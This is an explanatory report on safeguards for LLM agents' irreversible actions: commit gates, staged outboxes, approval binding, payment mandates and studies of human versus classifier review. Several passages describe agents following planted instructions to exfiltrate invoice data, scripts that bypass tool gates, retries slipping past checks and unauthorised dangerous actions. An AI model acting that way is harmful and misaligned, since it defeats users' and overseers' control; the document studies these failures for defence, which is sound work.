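Duplicates can occur without any restore. If the connection drops after the provider makes a refund but before its reply arrives, the agent sees an error and cannot tell whether the refund went through. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first call did not run, repeating the call is harmless, or the service removes duplicates.

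Sah, Sah and colleagues tested this by interrupting agents' calls at different moments. The table shows the share of runs that recovered correctly in four workflows with two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. It counts only runs in which the agent could do the task when there was no fault.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
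| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the outside system, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Keys helped little here because a key works only if the service supports it. Across all 12 workflows, only three services supported keys, and agents with keys recovered from a lost reply in 33% of cases. When Sah, Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The services were simulated, but the result suggests that much of the problem lies with the services rather than the models.

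Where a service does not support keys, the agent's software can check whether the first call took effect before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. *Atomix* (2026), which combines retries with compensation, also reports its greatest benefit when a call fails after taking effect but before returning a reply. A half-finished change is harder to handle because detecting it does not provide a way to repair it. In that situation, checking before retrying recovered only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment whose state the software could inspect.

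The company faces the same risk if it restores its customer database to the night before the agent's work. The restored database will again show 140 double charges and no refunds, although the provider has already paid out about $8,400. Before the agent starts again, the company should download the provider's list of refunds and enter them in the restored database. If the list is missing any refunds, the payment-based keys prevent the agent from issuing them twice, as long as the provider still has the keys on record.

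## Commit gates for actions that cannot be undone

A company can't take back a sent email, but it can use a commit gate to control when an agent's email goes out. The gate stores the agent's request and sends the email only when set conditions are met. These conditions may include automated checks, a person's sign-off, or both.

The simplest gate approves or rejects each request as it arrives. A staged commit instead collects the effects the agent requests during a whole phase of work, freezes the list so that the agent can't add to it, checks the effects together, and then releases or discards the list. This can catch problems that aren't visible in any single request. A $60 refund looks ordinary, and so does an email that mentions it. If a reviewer sees both next to the merge of the two Lang accounts, they may notice that the email would tell one customer about another customer's payment.

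### Two-phase commit and the outbox

Databases have a similar problem when one transaction involves several machines. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic solution, two-phase commit. A coordinator sends each machine a request to prepare its part of the change. A machine that can make its part permanent saves it and replies that it is prepared, after which it can no longer back out on its own. If every machine is prepared, the coordinator tells them all to commit. If any machine replies that it can't commit, or takes too long to reply, the coordinator tells them all to abort. This prevents one machine from committing while another aborts.

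A normal commit with N machines takes 3N − 1 messages, or eight for three machines. If the coordinator fails after every machine has answered, the machines can't determine what it decided and have to wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport instead propose Paxos Commit, which uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do.

The company can't use two-phase commit for its whole job, because the protocol requires every participant to support a prepared state. The company's database can support one, but an ordinary mail server can only accept a message for delivery or refuse it.

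The transactional outbox solves the smaller problem of emailing customers about a merge that never happened, and it needs no support from the mail server. A program saves the outgoing email in its own database, in the same transaction as the merge. A second program reads the saved emails, sends them and marks each one as sent. If the merge fails, the database discards the email too.

If the second program crashes after sending an email but before marking it as sent, it will send the email again when it restarts, so the receiving system has to recognise duplicates. Even then, as *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) points out, the outbox doesn't guarantee that effects in different systems happen exactly once.

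### How Atomix decides when to release an action

*Atomix* extends the outbox idea from messages to any tool an agent can call. Each call goes through the tool's adapter, a small piece of code that records which resources the call reads or changes, such as a customer account, and classifies the call's effect.

| Effect class | While the agent works | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible or compensable, such as a hotel booking | Runs at once and returns the real reply | Becomes final | Atomix compensates for it |
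| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | Waits, and the agent gets a reply that says "staged" | Takes effect | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Waits, and the agent gets a reply that says "queued" | Leaves the gate | Atomix discards it |

The effects of one phase of work form a transaction. When every call in the phase has finished, the scaffold seals the transaction so no more effects can be added. Atomix rejects any late call that would add one and aborts the transaction. Without the seal, an agent could add another email after the check.

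A sealed transaction may have to wait for other agents. Atomix numbers reads and effects in order, and e(T) is the highest number in transaction T. For each resource r, the scaffold also keeps a marker, frontier(r). It moves the marker up to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touched r has committed or aborted. T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

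This means that no earlier work on any of those resources is still outstanding. Atomix then makes two further checks, so the whole procedure looks roughly like this:

```
commit(T):
    if T is not sealed: abort
    if frontier(r) < e(T) for any resource r in T: wait
    if any resource has changed since T read it: abort and retry
    if the company's own check refuses T: abort
    release the held actions in order, accept the rest as final
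```

Suppose a support agent is changing the address on the elder Peter Lang's account in transaction 41, while the merge agent prepares an email about the same account in transaction 42. Transaction 42 is sealed first but must wait because transaction 41 is unfinished. When transaction 41 commits, the marker for the account moves to 42. Atomix then finds that the account has changed since the merge agent read it, discards the email and has the merge agent retry with the new address. If the support agent hangs, transaction 42 waits until the scaffold abandons transaction 41. Work on other customers' accounts continues because each account has its own marker.

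### The customer emails under Atomix

As with saved plans, the company should give each customer a separate transaction, so that one bad pair doesn't block the rest.

The company also has to choose a class for the refunds. If it labels them compensable, because it can charge a card again, Atomix makes each refund at once, and the provider pays out before anyone has checked the merge. If it labels them irreversible, Atomix holds them with the emails. For the Langs, the sealed list would then look like this:

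```
merge    account 1533 into account 1207       buffered
refund   $60 to the card on account 1533      held
email    to the holder of account 1207        held
```

The company could add a check that rejects any pair of accounts with two active subscriptions and different cards. Atomix would then discard all three entries. The provider and the father would never learn about them, so the company would have nothing to compensate.

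Without that check, Atomix would release all three, because it doesn't verify that an action is right. In a test with 22 invalid commits, it let them all through on its own and none when its developers installed a suitable check.

### Testing the gate

Atomix tested the gate with a workflow that sent messages to a real mail and web endpoint. In 500 trials, one of five events should have stopped the message: a failed tool, an abandoned plan, out-of-date information, a refusal by the final check or a timeout. Each event had 100 trials.

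| Method | Invalid messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |
| Snapshot replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

The saga stopped the message only when the final check refused it. In the other cases the message had already gone out, and no compensating step could recall it. Snapshot replay restored the agent after a tool failure or a timeout, and the agent then sent the message again. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid trials, so the gate's result of zero didn't come from blocking everything.

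Atomix's score of zero follows almost directly from its design, since it sends nothing before the commit and every invalid transaction aborted before then. The test mainly shows that the software works as intended. Two older methods also scored zero once the developers had written special code for the email tool, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The wrong label is a more serious concern because people often disagree about whether an action can be undone. An adapter can also list too few affected resources. In another test, this mistake let conflicting changes through in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many resources only made agents wait longer.

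In a separate experiment on fault recovery, GPT-4.1 carried out retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, while the developers made about 30% of its tool calls fail or misbehave. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task and left no duplicate or half-finished effects. The clean success rate was 57% with Atomix, 53% with snapshot replay, and 0 to 7% with six other methods.

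With 30 runs per method, the gap between Atomix and snapshot replay is a single run. In a larger test with fewer faults, Atomix succeeded in 59% of runs and snapshot replay in 54%, which is also too close to show which is better. When faults came in bursts, even the agent with no protection succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 67% for Atomix. These results don't show that Atomix recovers better than snapshot replay, so the company would choose it because it holds emails back.

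The commit rule prevented conflicts when four agents worked on the same orders, some cancelling them and others changing the address. Atomix had no conflicting changes in 100 runs, whereas locking an order only during each call led to about five per run. Locking the order for the agent's entire job also prevented conflicts, but each agent waited about 112 milliseconds on average.

### When records change while an email waits

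An action may wait for hours before release, and the gate has to determine which changes during that time matter. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, by changing the system just before each commit. Some changes, such as withdrawing the action's approval, made it unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit record, were harmless.

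All the main types of gate stopped every unsafe action that they had rules for, but they differed in how often they blocked an action after a harmless change. A gate that reacted to any change in the system always blocked it. A gate that checked whether the record's version had changed, much like Atomix, blocked it in 80% of cases. A gate that checked whether the action's stated safety conditions still held never blocked it.

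The last gate can catch only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list didn't cover, and all five got through. For the emails, the company may prefer the stricter version check, because redrafting an email takes very little work. It could use stated conditions for actions that take a lot of work to prepare again.

The gate also needs software to record the version number as the agent reads the data, rather than relying on the number the model writes in its request. Models sometimes wrote the wrong number, so 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change when the gate relied on it. No decisions did when the software recorded the number.

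As with a saved plan, nothing must change between the check and the action. When a harmful change came between them, checking was no safer than not checking. For an email, the gate can keep the customer's record locked until the mail server accepts the message.

None of this would stop the Langs' merge, which was a mistake from the start, so the gate also needs to check what the actions mean.

### Checking what the held actions mean

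*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks a whole task before it commits. The system makes local changes on a staged copy and puts outside actions in an outbox. It also records lineage, which shows which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Before the commit, the system checks the lineage, the staged changes, the waiting actions and the authority the user has given the agent.

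In Cordon's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, and the message may not quote the key exactly. But the message's lineage traces back through the summary to the key, so Cordon can hold the message unless the agent has authority to send such information to those colleagues.

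Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent broke a rule, for example by sending out data derived from a secret or deleting too many files. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards.

The workflows were designed around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle an unexpected one. The result does show that some violations are visible only across several steps. Cordon didn't measurably reduce success on ordinary tasks. The success rate on τ-bench was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on Terminal-Bench it was 100% either way. When Cordon asked for approval in the risky workflows and always received it, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

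Cordon would need a rule to stop the email to the elder Peter Lang. Its lineage would show that the $60 payment came from account 1533. But every legitimate email about a merge also uses information from two accounts, so a rule against mixing accounts would block them all. The company would have to specify in the rule which differences between accounts suggest two separate people.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, focus on the beliefs behind an action. Agents often save notes that they or other agents use later, and a wrong note can lead to a wrong refund. MemTX treats each new note as tentative. Before it commits a note, it checks four things:

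- The agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
- The note is still within the period for which it is valid.
- It doesn't conflict with another note about the same fact.
- It doesn't depend on a note that someone is withdrawing.

MemTX blocks every irreversible call while a relevant tentative note is pending. For example, an agent that has noted that order 841 qualifies for a refund must commit or discard that note before it can make the refund.

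In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any of five models. The eight other methods led to harm in 3 to 12 cases, depending on the method and model. On a broader set of 90 tasks, MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the models. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, MemTX succeeded on 76% of tasks, compared with 78% for a version of Cordon that Li and colleagues extended.

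The checks on the notes probably helped more than the gate did. Removing the gate made no difference on the 90 tasks, but on a harder set, the agent without it failed every case that involved acting on an outdated note. Li and colleagues also wrote the test cases themselves, since no existing benchmark covered these failures.

MemTX doesn't check whether a committed note supports the action. If the agent notes with 90% confidence that the two Peter Langs are one person, and no other note contradicts this, MemTX commits the note and allows the refund. An agent can also get around the checks by accident. In some tests, MemTX rejected an outdated note, the agent tried again, and MemTX accepted it because the retry no longer looked late. In others, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source. Every method failed all of those cases with every model.

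Another possible check measures how much the agent's evidence affects its decision. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that works in short cycles and keeps each cycle's results only if they pass validation. One test compares the model's confidence in its code with and without the evidence it has gathered, and the agent tries again if the evidence makes little difference. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over the best existing agents, but this measures the quality of analysis, not the prevention of harm. The test wouldn't help the Langs either, because their matching names and addresses would make the model more confident.

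For the account merge, a rule based on the customers' cards and subscriptions is simpler and more likely to work than any of these general checks, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

### Calls that go around the gate

A gate in front of the agent's tools can intercept only the calls that go through those tools. If the agent can run its own programs, it could write a short script that sends an email directly through the mail provider, and neither Atomix nor Cordon could hold that email.

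*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate at the edge of the sandbox instead. The agent runs in an isolated machine whose shared files and network traffic all pass through the gate. An email request looks the same at the gate whether it came from a tool or a script. The gate adds only about 1 to 2 milliseconds to each file operation or request.

However, a gate in this position has less information. A tool call may specify "refund payment 88", while the network shows only a request to a web address with some data attached. Rules about refunds are harder to write at that level. Hempel and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two types of gate.

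The company can also give the mail provider's password to the gate alone, just as it keeps live keys out of a staged copy. This works only if the agent has no other way to send messages, such as a form on the company's website.

### When only one of two actions succeeds

A gate can hold several irreversible actions together, but it has to release them one at a time. If the provider makes the refund and the mail server then rejects the email, the company is left with a partial commit that it can't undo.

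Atomix retries the failed action a limited number of times. If it still fails, Atomix stops and records what went through and what didn't, so that a person can deal with it. A better gate couldn't prevent these partial results, because the outside services would have to cooperate, as participants do in two-phase commit. Some services offer something close to a prepared state. For example, a shop can usually reserve money on a card and later collect or release it, but the same can't be expected of an email.

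Another reason to release the email last is that the company can still send it later if the first attempt fails after the refund has gone through.

If the reply to an action is lost, the gate should confirm that the first attempt had no effect before it tries again, as any caller should. Cordon follows a similar rule after a crash. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) describes a gate that also uses up an action's approval before sending the action, and keeps the action reserved while the outcome is unknown. Some emails may therefore stay unsent until someone checks the provider's records, but customers won't get them twice.

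### When the next step needs the reply

When a gate holds an action, it also holds back the reply, which the agent may need to continue. Hempel and colleagues handle this in three ways. The agent can change files on a staged copy and see the results at once. If the agent needs only a confirmation of an outgoing request, the gate holds the request and returns a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real content, as when it fetches a web page, the gate has to allow or block the request before the agent can continue.

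In KAIROS, fixed rules release most actions and hold the rest for a second model to decide on. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, using simulated tools instead of the actual sandbox, attackers succeeded in 2.7% of cases, compared with 47.0% without protection, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the gate refused every doubtful action instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7% of those tasks, with no measurable gain in security.

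Placeholders worked less well on open-ended tasks, where later steps depend more on earlier results. In tests on another benchmark, where attackers had planted instructions, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with the gate and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%. The rate could fall further in a long job with many held actions.

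The agent may also base later steps on an action that never happens. If the gate refuses a refund after the agent has received a placeholder, the agent's record still suggests that the refund is on its way. KAIROS can't rewrite that record, so it notifies the agent that the action did not happen. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), calls that need the result of a held call wait for it, and the software cancels them if the agent cancels the held call.

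Some replies supply only a detail. The email to a customer might quote the provider's reference number for the refund, which doesn't exist until the gate releases the refund. The agent can leave a marked blank in the draft for the gate to fill in before sending the email, so a reviewer can approve everything except the number in advance.

Other replies determine what the agent should do next. Suppose the company notices the two cards and has the agent draft a message asking the elder Peter Lang whether both accounts are his. The agent can't use a placeholder for his answer, so it has to leave the Langs' accounts alone until the company releases the message and he replies. It can continue with other customers in the meantime.

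## Human sign-off at the point of no return

When a commit gate holds an email or a payment, a company will often want a person to decide whether to release it. Software can ensure that the action the person approves is the one that runs. It is much less certain that the person will notice a mistake, and several studies from 2026 measured how often people do.

### How the agent waits for an answer

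Cloudflare's *Actions*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a typical arrangement. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only for certain inputs, such as refunds above $50. When the agent calls that tool, the toolkit creates an approval request instead of running the tool. The request shows a person the tool's name, the exact input, the permissions it needs, a short summary and a risk rating. If the person approves, the toolkit runs the tool and gives the agent the result. If the person rejects it, the tool never runs, and the person can add a reason.

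For a quick decision, the agent pauses. If the answer may take hours or days, the toolkit saves the request and ends the agent's turn. Someone can answer later from a dashboard, and the toolkit restarts the agent where it left off. A second click on "approve" does nothing, so two managers who both approve a refund won't pay it twice.

### Tying approval to one exact action

If a manager approves a $60 refund and the agent then changes the amount to $600, the approval should no longer count. If the approval gate carries out the action itself, it can save the request it showed the manager and run only that version. If another program carries out the action, the approval has to identify exactly what the manager saw, which it can do with a hash, a short code computed from all the details of the request. If any detail changes, so does the hash.

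```
ask(action):
    show the action to a reviewer
    if the reviewer approves: save approval {hash(action), expiry time}

release(action, approval):
    if hash(action) differs from approval.hash: refuse
    if the approval has expired or someone has used it: refuse
    mark the approval as used
    carry out the action
```

The hash has to cover everything that affects the outcome. If it covers an attachment's name but not its contents, the agent could change the file after the manager approves the email. The approval request should also show the recipient and amount from the tool call, because the agent's own description of the action may be wrong.

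A shop that sells to an agent can't see inside the customer's software, so it needs proof of approval that it can check itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a standard for purchases by agents, provides this through signed documents called mandates. A purchase with the customer present works like this:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain the hash of that checkout.
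3. A trusted screen shows the purchase and payment to the customer, who signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. The shop checks that the hash in the purchase mandate matches its own checkout before it completes the sale.

If the price changes after the customer signs, the new checkout has a different hash, so the signature doesn't cover it. AP2 also forbids using a language model to run the trusted screen, so the agent can't show the customer its own description of the purchase there.

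The customer can instead sign an open mandate, which sets limits for a purchase the agent will choose later. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, cites a budget and a list of allowed payment methods as examples of these limits. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the shop and the card provider check it against the limits. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The agent can't present another open mandate until it has proof that the previous attempt failed.

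With an open mandate, the customer approves a range of possible purchases, and nobody sees the final one before the agent makes it. An agent with permission to spend $100 on running shoes could buy the wrong size without breaking any limit. The quality of the sign-off therefore depends on how well the customer chose the limits.

### What products and official guidance require

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems used approval requests as of April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, that agent asks users to confirm high-impact actions and requires them to supervise it on certain websites. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that agents companies build for their own staff need a person's approval for any write action by default. The agent's author can change this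 setting.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, payments and sending messages. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and suggests letting users add their own limits.

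IMDA advises organisations to send reviewers short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. A yes-or-no answer is enough for a simple action, but a reviewer may need to edit a plan before approving it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for the decision.

IMDA also recommends checking the reviewers. If they rarely reject or change anything, or answer very quickly, they may be approving without thinking. Neither sign is conclusive, since someone reviewing a very reliable agent would also reject few requests.

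IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action if nobody is available to answer the approval request. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent can ask its user for feedback but sometimes carries on without it. For the customer emails, the company should follow IMDA's advice, because an unsent email can go out the next day.

One of IMDA's case studies describes how Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tries to limit how often its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval. Reading files needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. It asks again if a command looks suspicious, such as a routine download with an extra instruction to write a file, even if the user has approved similar commands. Lasting approvals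 save the user a lot of clicking, but a permanent one also covers future commands that the user has never seen.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved the request.

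Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, while the classifier caught 800 that the testers approved. Both missed 110. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

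Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with files to lose. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

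One reason may be that people care more about what an agent will do than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Users can also improve a plan, and they may reject many plans because they want a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

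Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only after something looks wrong. That can work for code, which the user can usually restore, but not for emails.

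Users' settings show the same trend. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they make these decisions. In the survey, 107 people answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the true share could well be higher. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds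 defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Sixty-two percent said they would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56% would never allow full administrator rights. These answers are self-reported, and there is good reason to doubt them because the testers approved so many clearly dangerous commands.

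Salerno and colleagues also recommend that software distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting the whole approach. Suppose a manager refuses the email to the elder Peter Lang because the two accounts belong to different people. If the agent learns only about that refusal, it may reword the email and ask again. The manager needs a way to stop the merge and the refund as well.

### When a permitted action completes a forbidden task

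A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the reason it is harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

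The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. The email is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when the agent asks to send a file to someone the user has ruled out.

To find cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and, like Cordon, tracks lineage. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the monitor assumes that

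L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source of every file the agent read, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This is cautious, but sources alone can't settle the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent produced the file against what the user allowed.

The monitor then gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It gives "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for evidence of safety.

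### What a reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The fourth version, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, combined the same facts as the full log into a statement of the action's effect. For the invoices, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement did not label the action a violation, and reviewers could open the records behind it.

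| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

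Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts around the effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

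The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of all violations, although half of the requests they saw were bad. In real work, where bad requests are much rarer, they would probably miss a larger share.

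The ledger can also mislead reviewers if the monitor gets the facts wrong. The study with volunteers didn't test this, because they saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions. When Hossain and colleagues turned off the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 for the full version.

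They also used the monitor as a gate, without any reviewer, for two small open models. The gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

| Model | Gate | Harmful actions carried out, of 120 runs with an attack | Ordinary tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 | 106 |

These results depend on a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 64% of cumulative violations, and Llama completed only 77% of ordinary tasks because the gate blocked so many unknown cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases, which software can't decide, to a person with a note of what evidence is missing.

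For the elder Peter Lang, a plain request would ask the manager to approve an email to the holder of account 1207. A request in the style of the ledger might look like this:

```
Task:      merge duplicate accounts, refund double charges,
           email the customers about the changes
Action:    email to the holder of account 1207
Effect:    tells this customer about a $60 payment made from account 1533
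Evidence:  both accounts have active subscriptions
           the accounts use different cards
```

A manager could spot this problem in a few seconds. But a monitor that only tracks sources would supply just the third entry, so the company would have to add the evidence about subscriptions and cards.

### Letting people write the rules in advance

People might make better decisions if they set rules before the agent starts instead of answering each request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

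One group approved every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the person. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person, including setup |
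|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides which actions to ask about | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because people avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

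Yan's comparison has some weaknesses. After random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group only. People who chose "never" also saw no requests of that kind, so those who still had to decide may have been more permissive to begin with. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Every participant in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many users would welcome such a call even though they hadn't asked for it.

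In the second group, the model correctly identified all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. Automated review that detects a doubtful action gives little protection if the next step is a prompt that people tend to accept.

People refused far more bad actions in Yan's study and Hossain and colleagues' study than in Anthropic's. The studies differed in their participants, their tasks and how common bad requests were. Bad requests made up seven of 18 in Yan's study and half in Hossain and colleagues', while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among possibly dozens of harmless ones. The company's merges are closer to Anthropic's setup, with perhaps two mistakes among 2,000.

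### Replacing routine sign-off with automated review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. For most other actions, the classifier runs a quick check for anything that looks dangerous, then a slower check on whatever the first one flags.

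The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from influencing the classifier with its explanations and keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

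In an early test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Claude had taken without the user's authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

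Anthropic justifies the change mainly by the comparison with what people do, along with its finding that fewer interruptions let users produce more. It also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

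Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against the latest models with no extra safeguards, so the classifier had little to stop. The classifier did worse in tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, missing 12% of attacks overall, and 7% after Anthropic used some of them to improve it.

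The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that people can't reliably approve every step, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries most about attackers. A software package might tell the agent to download files before running tests, using a second package that secretly copies the user's data. The command would look like an ordinary part of the job, and Willison doubts any version of auto mode could stop it. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

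Wang and colleagues object to automated review more generally. They argue that only the user knows what the user wants, and that no model can recover a preference the user never stated. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. Hiding tool results from the classifier makes this harder, but it also hides some of the facts the classifier would need.

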